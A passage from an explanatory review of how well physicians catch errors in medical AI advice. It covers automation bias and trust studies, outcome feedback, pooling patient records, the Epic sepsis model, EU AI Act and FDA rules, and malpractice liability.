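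Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they did not simply defer to it. They failed to benefit from correct advice about as often as they failed to resist wrong advice, in a little over a third of the relevant cases.

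The citations seemed to matter a great deal. When CORA was wrong and physicians thought none of its citations supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a citation supported it (76.9% of the time) than when they thought none did (34.0%).

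Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but they did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who already half believed a wrong answer may have been more likely both to see support for it in a citation and to switch to it. There were also only 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Because physicians always answered alone first, some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

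In other studies, physicians rejected correct advice more often. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and its precursors in videos of the esophagus, with and without AI. In 16% of all assessments, the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong although the AI had been right. In later interviews, many could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right."

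That 16% understates the problem because it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the endoscopist was already right. Endoscopists corrected only 86 (36%) of the 240 diagnoses that they had gotten wrong without the AI and the AI got right. They did better when the AI was wrong, keeping 50 of their 70 correct diagnoses (71%).

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that doctors were much more willing to follow an AI. They showed 100 ear images to 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in South Korea, first without an AI's diagnoses and three months later with them. The AI got the main diagnosis right in 95% of the images, while the doctors' initial accuracy ranged from 54% for junior residents to 79% for professors. When a doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctor adopted the AI's diagnosis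 79% of the time. Doctors rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 71 of those cases.

The published counts imply that these doctors accepted at least 84% of the correct advice that could have helped them and kept about 70% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The table compares the three studies.

| | Accepted correct advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
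|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin questions | 64% | 65% |
| Roser and colleagues, esophagus videos | 36% | 71% |
| Yi and colleagues, ear images | at least 84% | about 70% |

Acceptance of correct advice varied far more than resistance to wrong advice. Doctors who accepted more of the correct advice did not also accept more of the wrong advice. They should have if automation bias were simply a general readiness to believe machines. However, each study had 70 or fewer cases in which a doctor with the right answer received wrong advice, so the similarity in the last column could be a coincidence.

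Physicians can also underuse language models when they have to ask them for help. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed good answers, and others may not have known what to ask.

"Algorithm aversion" is psychologists' term for the tendency to distrust advice because it comes from an algorithm. Medical Economics, summarizing an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The Danish non-adopters fit that pattern, but the physicians who followed the labels in the 2026 experiments do not, at least on average.

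### What experience protects against

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then another 40, of which 12 came with wrong ones.

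| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were more than twice as likely to be right as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. All the radiologists had suggestions throughout, so they might have made some of the same errors without them, as happened when Cusacovich and colleagues hid the suggestions.

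The esophagus study found no such advantage. By the published counts, the four experts kept 13 of 18 correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong (72%), and the 18 non-experts kept 37 of 52 (71%). Experts accepted correct advice in 28% of the cases where it could have helped, compared with 38% for non-experts. Roser and colleagues also report that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, which they attribute to algorithm aversion. That finding rests on five changes by experts and six by non-experts, some of which may have been ordinary second thoughts after rewatching a video.

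In the ear study, the three professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they ended up with the correct one 42% of the time, compared with 17% for junior residents, so most of the professors' rejections were still mistakes. Senior residents started 14 points behind the professors in accuracy but finished 4 points ahead, at 93.8% against 89.7%. The professors would have reached 95% by accepting the AI's diagnosis every time.

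Yi and colleagues found that the professors could be misled too, and sometimes changed a correct finding of neither main disease to a diagnosis of disease after seeing the AI's answer. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because the two readings were three months apart and doctors also changed right answers that the AI had agreed with.

Experience seems to help physicians mainly by improving their own answers. That makes wrong suggestions easier to recognize, but experience also makes physicians more confident in their own mistakes. It does not reliably teach them when to trust a particular AI. In the Danish experiment, clinics' use of technology predicted whether a physician used the AI, but age and the quality of a clinic's antibiotic prescribing did not. Adopters were more common in clinics where physicians held more consultations by video and email.

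An experienced radiologist can look at a mammogram and see that a suggestion is wrong. The physicians in the 2026 experiments could not have been expected to use their experience this way, because the disease was made up and an experienced pediatrician knew no more about it than a new graduate did.

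## What kind of feedback corrects misplaced trust

A November 2026 study by Jones, Wong and colleagues, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people can learn to stop following an unreliable AI. When participants received feedback on each answer, an AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of them in the next conversation, compared with 21% for an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. These results seem to contradict the July experiments, in which most physicians still favored the high-labeled group after receiving feedback on 60 patients.

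Jones and colleagues gave participants answer feedback, while the physicians had only outcome feedback. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, although the participants with answer feedback also learned less than the headline figures suggest.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had chosen.

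In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 students received feedback after each conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 received none. Because the researchers had run these experiments at different times, they repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. In Experiment 4, everyone received feedback, and some of the 386 US adults played the adviser in place of the AI.

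| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participants sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participants sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
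| Experiment 4: feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be chance.

The 67% and 21% come from Experiment 3, where the adviser always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. So the 67% who followed the previously reliable AI gave up a correct answer they had been very confident in. They had learned from feedback that the AI was usually right, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Without feedback, the same AI persuaded only 38%.

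Participants also learned less when they were unsure of their own answers. In Experiment 1, after the AI had been wrong four times in a row, participants rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% still switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance. The physicians rated their AI as fairly reliable, but the students' behavior suggests that a lower rating would not necessarily have changed which patients they treated.

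In Experiment 3, some students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. A hint is closer to the labels the physicians saw. With feedback, hints from a reliable source persuaded 25% and hints from an unreliable one persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but feedback still helped people tell good hints from bad ones. The lack of conversation is therefore a poor explanation for why the physicians kept following the labels.

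Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see errors. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, which left little room for trust to grow. The conclusion fits Experiment 3 less well, since feedback there raised the reliable AI's success from 38% to 67%.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) also found that errors affect trust more than successes do. In their simulation, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. Participants trusted the adviser less after mistakes, even though the mistakes were always corrected, but they did not trust an AI more for catching them.

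The finding that people need feedback comes only from psychology students at one US university, because Experiment 4 had no group without feedback. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and the five conversations took place in a single session. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation.

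### Why a verdict teaches more than a recovery

The AI's labels in the physicians' experiments carried no information, so it was more like the adviser that was right half the time than the one that was always wrong. An adviser that is always wrong is much easier to detect, and even useful, since one can do the opposite of what it advises.

Likelihood ratios show how much more a person can learn from answer feedback. Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI is right 80% of the time or only guessing. Each error is 2.5 times as likely if the AI is guessing (0.5/0.2), and each correct answer is 0.625 times as likely (0.5/0.8). After two errors and two correct answers, the ratio is

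2.5² × 0.625² ≈ 2.4

in favor of guessing. After four errors in a row, it is 2.5⁴, or about 39.

If correct labels would have meant recovery rates of 80% among treated patients labeled high and 60% among those labeled low, all 60 patients together gave the average physician in Experiment 1 a ratio of about 3.1 against the labels. Four verdicts on a guessing AI provide nearly as much evidence as those 60 patients. Under the same assumptions, a low-labeled patient who takes the drug is only 1.17 times as likely to recover if the labels are wrong as if they are right (0.7/0.6). A low-labeled patient who takes it and stays ill is slight evidence in the labels' favor.

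The difference arises because an answer key shows that a wrong answer to a physics question is wrong, but a wrong label does not lead to a recognizably wrong outcome.

Physicians in a clinic usually have worse feedback than those in the experiments, who saw every outcome immediately. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life is often late, missing or hard to attribute to the advice. A man who skips hormone therapy because of an AI's label may not develop metastases for ten years, by which time he may have another doctor. A patient who gets better may never come back to say so. Even complete records never show what would have happened with the other choice.

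### What physicians learn from their own patients

Studies of medical records show that physicians do respond to outcomes. Gong (2018) tracked how physicians treated brain aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) across hospitals and years. Physicians were more likely to choose a treatment if they had used it on more patients or if their patients had done better after it. This may be sensible, since physicians can get better at a procedure with practice. But it could also lead them to keep choosing a treatment that seems successful mainly because of which patients received it.

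Physicians seem to react more strongly to harm from treating than to harm from not treating. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied 530 Ontario physicians who each had a patient hospitalized with a major bleed while taking warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. For each physician, they compared similar patients treated in the 90 days before and after the bleed.

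The odds that a patient would receive warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed (95% confidence interval 0% to 38%). A physician who had been prescribing it to 60% of such patients would then prescribe it to about 54%. But when a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, physicians did not prescribe it significantly more often afterward.

That pattern resembles the neglect of untreated patients in experiments on causal illusion. A stroke in an untreated patient is evidence about what happens without the drug, but physicians seem to have given it less weight than a bleed in a treated patient. Another possible reason is that physicians feel responsible for a bleed caused by a prescription but regard a stroke as part of the disease. A single bleed was also weak evidence about a drug whose risks physicians already knew.

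Obstetricians react to single cases too. According to UMass Amherst, a 2021 study by the health economist Manasvini Singh covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. After a cesarean with complications, a physician was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. After a vaginal delivery with complications, a physician was 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a cesarean next. The ranges reflect different statistical models.

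These shifts are small, but the previous patient's complications are usually almost no guide to what the next patient needs. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, call the pattern "win-stay-lose-shift" and note that it can be a good rule when consecutive cases are alike, which these deliveries were not. Complications two, three or four patients earlier had no effect on the physician's choice of delivery method, and even the last patient's stopped mattering after 72 hours. A physician who was learning which method worked better would have used all of those cases.

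More experienced physicians switched more often. Li and Colby report that switching slightly worsened outcomes for mothers and babies, and that physicians who relied on the rule had worse results over time. *What Passed Is Past?*, a conference paper on the same behavior, is less negative about the long run because it found that frequent switching went along with significant improvement among the worst-performing physicians. It also simulated an obstetrician who learned rationally from published evidence, and concluded that Bayesian learning alone could not explain the switching.

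In *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*, surgeons said they tried to learn from complications without overcorrecting for isolated cases, and relied on colleagues' advice. They also thought they should change their practice because of a poor decision, not merely a poor outcome.

Physicians in these studies noticed outcomes and changed what they did, but they had more trouble weighing each outcome correctly. One recent or alarming case could influence them more than many ordinary ones. The July experiments contained no alarming cases, such as a bleed or a stroke. The evidence against the labels was in dozens of unremarkable recoveries, which a physician would have had to count.

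### Teaching people to compare

Teaching people which cases to compare has worked better than showing them more cases, which does not seem to be enough. In the experiment by Barberia and colleagues, students who saw 288 patients overrated a useless drug about as much as those who saw 48.

In one such lesson, instructors present an ordinary object to teenagers as a product that improves physical and mental performance, and let them try it. They then reveal that it does nothing and explain that the trial lacked a comparison with how people perform without it. The lesson weakened the illusion in an early experiment.

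*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested the lesson more widely in Spain. After a pilot with 287 students, the researchers gave the lesson to 1,668 students at 40 schools and found medium-to-large reductions in causal illusions. Six months later, a follow-up with 353 students still found a benefit.

Scarce budgets and side effects can also weaken the illusion by leading people to treat less often. Treating less often is hard to recommend for real care, because it harms patients when the drug works.

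None of these experiments tested physicians who were using an AI. The trial in Pakistan came closest, but it could not show whether its AI course helped, and its physicians never learned what happened to any patient.

The lesson also covers only part of what the physicians needed. It can help them recognize a useless drug, as in Experiment 2, but someone who learned it perfectly could still accept a wrong label.

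Vinas and colleagues mention another approach, in which users give their own opinion before they see the AI's. That might help a radiologist, who can read a scan unaided. Physicians in the July experiments would have had little basis for an opinion, because they knew nothing about a patient except the label.

Software could also show physicians how many patients with each label had recovered with the drug and without it, so that they would not have to remember 60 outcomes. Vinas and colleagues did not test this. It might not be enough, since Ng and colleagues found that people can know both rates and still see a cause where there is none. Each physician would also still have too few patients to judge the label.

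### What pooling adds

Combining several physicians' records makes up for the small number of patients each one sees. Suppose that, if the labels were right, 70% of treated high-labeled patients would recover but only 50% of treated low-labeled ones. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The calculation is

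n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90.2

or 91 treated patients in each group after rounding up.

The average physician in Experiment 1 treated about 17 low-labeled patients and, working alone, would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 20-point difference in recovery rates between low- and high-labeled patients. Six physicians who pooled their records would have had about 100 low-labeled patients and 160 high-labeled ones. They would have seen about 70% of each group recover, with a margin of error of 11 points on the difference, and could have ruled out a 20-point gap.

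This comparison assumes that untreated patients in the two groups recover equally often. Without that assumption, physicians have to compare the two ΔPs, which takes more data. The table extends the earlier calculation for one physician in Experiment 1.

| Physicians who pool their records | Patients | Margin of error on the difference between the two ΔPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 points |
| 6 | 360 | 23 points |
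| 17 | 1,020 | 14 points |
| 105 | 6,300 | 5.5 points |

No physician individually had much evidence that the labels were wrong, but the 105 together had more than enough to show it. Seventeen physicians together would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

The physicians would have had to pool the patients' outcomes, though, rather than their own opinions. The average effectiveness judgments already combine 105 opinions, and they were 18.5 points higher for high-labeled patients. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but the label pushed most of the errors the same way. Comparing impressions at a meeting could have left the physicians more confident in the AI.

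### Why more records can strengthen a wrong conclusion

Pooling reduces chance error but not confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated patients differ from the start. The design of the July experiments ruled this out. In a real clinic, physicians may choose whom to treat based on how ill patients are, and an AI's label can affect that choice.

Suppose half of the patients with each label are mildly ill and half are severely ill. The drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% in mild cases and from 20% to 40% in severe ones, whatever the label. Physicians give it to all high-labeled patients. They expect it to help low-labeled patients less, so among these they give it only to those who are severely ill.

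| | Who they are | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-labeled, treated | Mild and severe cases | 60% |
| Low-labeled, treated | Severe cases only | 40% |
| Low-labeled, untreated | Mild cases only | 60% |

The drug helps everyone by 20 points. But in the records, treated patients labeled high do better than treated patients labeled low, and patients labeled low do worse with the drug than without it. A hospital with a million such records would become very sure that the AI was right and that the drug harmed patients labeled low.

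If the records include how ill each patient was, analysts can compare patients who were similarly ill, but they cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. In the warfarin study, Choudhry and colleagues compared each physician's patients before and after the bleed, so that differences between physicians could not explain the result. They also checked prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, blood pressure drugs that physicians have no reason to avoid after a bleed on warfarin. Those prescriptions did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that physicians had begun to prescribe less of everything.

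Randomization deals with unrecorded differences as well. A hospital could randomly choose which physicians see the AI's label, which would show whether patients do better when physicians see it. To find out whether the label is correct, researchers have to randomize the drug within each labeled group, or apply the label to patients from an earlier randomized trial, as Spratt and colleagues did for prostate cancer. The two tests can have different results, because a correct label doesn't help patients if physicians ignore it or would have made the same choices without it.

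Trial results can also help judge physicians' own choices. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) examines how to tell whether a doctor does better than the "naive" strategy of giving everyone the treatment that did best in a trial. It describes a situation in which the patients doctors think most likely to be harmed are, on average, more likely to benefit.

In Experiment 1, the physicians' choices would have healed about 34 of 60 patients on average, while giving everyone the drug would have healed 42. A hospital that knew from a trial that 70% of patients recover with the drug could notice that only 56% of its own were recovering. Its patients would have to be comparable to those in the trial, but it would not need to know why physicians had treated some and not others.

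### A sepsis model that failed the count

Hospitals have found faulty tools by checking their predictions against patient records. One was a model from Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use. The model scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff could treat them sooner. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center.

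Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but at Michigan it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

A physician on the ward would have had trouble noticing this. Sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays, so someone who cared for 100 patients would have seen about seven cases, and the model's most serious failures were alerts that never appeared. Counting thousands of stays made those failures visible.

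The sepsis model was easier to check than the labels in the July experiments, because no record can show whether a patient was "highly sensitive" to a drug. The model predicted an event, and each patient's record eventually showed whether the event had occurred, which is close to answer feedback.

Treatment can distort even this kind of check. If an alert prompts a physician to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the record will show no sepsis, and a useful warning will count as a false alarm. A hospital that monitors such a tool needs to record what staff did after each alert. Preferably, the software would also score some patients without showing anyone the result.

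## What the findings imply for physician oversight of AI

Counting outcomes across thousands of patients can expose a faulty AI tool, but it takes time. Until that is done, patients depend largely on their physician to notice that the AI is wrong. The July experiments suggest that this protection is weaker than it sounds, although they tested only part of the reasoning for relying on it.

### Why a physician is supposed to make AI safe

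AI makes mistakes, but a physician sees its advice before acting on it and can reject the advice if it is bad. For this to protect patients, four things must be true:

1. Signs of the AI's mistake reach the physician.
2. The physician recognizes that something is wrong.
3. The physician traces the problem to the AI, and not to the patient, the treatment or bad luck.
4. The physician is free to depart from the AI's advice.

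If any step fails, the AI's mistake goes uncorrected. Suppose signs of a mistake reach the physician 80% of the time, and each of the three later steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it. The physician would then correct only 41% of the AI's mistakes (0.8⁴).

Vinas and colleagues left their physicians completely free to ignore the AI, and nobody would question or sue a physician for treating a low-labeled patient. The physicians still favored high-labeled patients on average, so freedom from outside pressure is not enough to make oversight work.

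Physicians saw each patient's outcome on the screen immediately, which seemed to give them signs of the AI's mistake. But the outcomes of one physician's patients were weak evidence against the labels, so some physicians may have weighed them sensibly and kept trusting the AI.

The useless drug in Experiment 2 was a better test of whether physicians recognize that something is wrong. The evidence against the drug was much stronger, and most physicians seem to have missed it. Even a physician who saw that the drug did nothing still had to realize that nobody could be "highly sensitive" to it. Vinas and colleagues did not ask about the AI's reliability in that experiment, so how many physicians realized this is unknown.

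The experiments also leave open how well physicians oversee an AI whose advice they can check against their own knowledge, as a radiologist can when reading a scan.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in many medical devices. *Article 14*, its provision on human oversight (European Commission, official text with amendments up to July 27, 2026), requires the companies that develop or market these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, or stop the system.

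On paper, this covers every step of the argument for oversight. Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the AI. But it does not require anyone to show that this awareness reduces mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the July experiments, for example, the physicians saw the label before every decision and had almost no other information.

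Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI, but it requires them to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. That is less than Vinas and colleagues describe when they write that the Act bars high-risk AI from operating autonomously and expects people to validate or reject its output.

Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone that date by a year, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

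The rules could change again before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that lawmakers rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the high-risk rules when they agreed on the July amendments. But a separate proposed revision of medical device law contains a similar change. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then cover medical devices only if the European Commission specifically applied them.

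The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposed revision, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Spanish outlet Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The revision was not law as of December 5.

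The Act originally required hospitals and other organizations that use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The July amendments weakened this duty, so these organizations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy.

### Who has to monitor the AI

The Act also gives duties to hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, these organizations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system performs, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

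The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor their systems too, by collecting and analyzing performance data throughout each system's lifetime, including data that hospitals may supply. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on planning this monitoring. Makers of medical devices can add the work to the monitoring that device law already requires.

Neither article requires comparing treated and untreated patients within each label, so a provider could collect years of data without learning whether a label about treatment benefit was right.

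Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a test like ArteraAI, which predicts the spread of cancer over ten years. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not later compare the test's labels with outcomes unless the labels were also in the patients' medical records.

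### What US guidance requires

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA issued final guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and describes the guidance as a clarification of its thinking. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it replaced a 2022 version and made only incremental changes.

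One condition rules out software that analyzes medical images. ArteraAI's test does so, and therefore cannot use the exemption.

The AI in the July experiments would not have met the exemption's condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, because physicians saw only the label, without the reasons for it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about software that qualifies for the exemption. They tested whether physicians can discover an error from their patients' outcomes, while the exemption is based on the assumption that physicians can discover it beforehand by examining the reasoning.

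The condition, as Covington quotes it, concerns only whether the software is intended to let physicians examine its reasoning, and a busy physician may never do so. Physicians who do examine it can be misled, as the AI's citations seem to have misled some doctors in the skin study by Chanda and colleagues.

According to the law firm AGG, in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA also warns of automation bias, meaning that clinicians may rely too much on software, when time is short, and it continues to regulate software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. But automation bias probably doesn't require time pressure, since Vinas and colleagues mention no time limit in their experiments and physicians still followed the labels.

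### Malpractice and the freedom to disagree

A physician who is legally free to override an AI may still hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on mock-jury studies led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one simulated case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. In another case, a patient died after a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% sided with the patient.

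Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The article does not give the percentages for those cases, so it is unclear how much the AI's disagreement with the radiologist increased support for the patient. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

The AI was right in both cases. When a physician correctly overrides a wrong AI, usually no patient is injured and so there is no lawsuit. But physicians don't know beforehand whether the AI is right. If they fear being blamed for ignoring an alarm, they have a reason to act on every alarm, including false ones. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans and tests to protect themselves.

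Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also looked at physicians who followed advice that turned out badly. In 2023 and 2024, they asked people to imagine a malpractice case about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her physician had consulted the hospital's usual AI system, which recommended either a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her in every version.

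Each participant read one of the four versions, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults acting as jurors, 1,358 German adults, and 248 physicians at four German university hospitals. The physicians acted as independent medical experts, on whom German courts rely heavily.

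| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published figure for German physicians in the third row is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

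For the same dose and harm, all three groups rated the physician's decision as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. Among German physicians, the AI's recommendation raised the rating most for the nonstandard dose, by about three-quarters of a point.

Tacconelli and colleagues instead grouped the ratings by the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated rejecting the advice as less reasonable than accepting it. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting received similar ratings. The researchers conclude that physicians have a strong legal incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care, and more freedom when it recommends something else.

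That conclusion is less certain for the German physicians, whose ratings do not clearly show that the type of advice mattered (p = 0.23). The researchers also set a generous limit for equivalence, counting two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. The German physicians' ratings of nonstandard advice are compatible with a preference of up to 0.67 points for accepting it.

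All the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole found even the least popular decision reasonable. However, they were giving ratings rather than reaching a verdict, and the study used only one medical case. The analysis also excluded nearly half of the US participants and over a third of the German physicians because they had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks.

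The two studies suggest that physicians are least free to disagree with an AI when its mistake matches usual practice. They seem to have more choice when the AI's label leads away from usual care, as ArteraAI's can when it indicates that a man will not benefit from hormone therapy. Neither study shows whether fear of a lawsuit changes what physicians do.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

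### Designs that might help physicians notice errors

Vinas and colleagues showed the label before the physician decided, which they say is the most common arrangement in practice. They mention asking for the physician's opinion first but did not test it. They cite a 2024 study by Ujué Agudo, Matute and others, in which people judged defendants in fictional criminal cases with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgment.

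Physicians who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. The doctors in the skin study always answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. In the July experiments, an opinion formed before seeing the label would have been a guess.

A second possibility is to tell physicians whether anyone has validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think that calling the AI experimental would have helped, but did not test this. Suppose the patients' outcomes are 3.1 times as likely if the AI's labels are wrong as if they are right. A physician who starts out 95% sure of a "validated" AI should end up 86% sure, while one who starts out 50% sure of an "experimental" AI should end up 24% sure. The second physician would probably stop following the labels, even though both had learned equally well from the same patients.

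The limited evidence on disclosing an AI's accuracy is mixed. Knowing the AI's error rate made mock jurors less inclined to blame the radiologist. But Huang and colleagues told Danish physicians exactly how accurate their AI was, and the physicians still gave its negative results too little weight.

Calling an AI "validated" could also do harm, because physicians can't tell from the word how the AI was tested or on whom. Epic's sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than the company had reported. Physicians would need to know which patients were in the test and whether it compared treated and untreated patients with each label.

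Software could also show physicians how patients have fared, by label and by treatment. Vinas and colleagues neither propose nor test this. If the 105 physicians in Experiment 1 had pooled their records and recovery rates had been exactly as programmed, the display would have looked like this:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| High-labeled patients | 70% of 2,813 | 20% of 337 |
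| Low-labeled patients | 70% of 1,755 | 20% of 1,395 |

The two rows match, so anyone could see that the drug worked equally well for both groups. A display of one physician's own patients would be much less reliable. The average physician left only three high-labeled patients untreated, so those patients' recovery rate could only have appeared as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, not the true 20%.

Even a pooled display could mislead if physicians had treated sicker patients in one group, and some people might still see an effect when the two rates are equal. Of the three designs, this one most directly addresses the problem the July physicians faced, but it has the least evidence behind it.

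### Accountable physicians or autonomous AI

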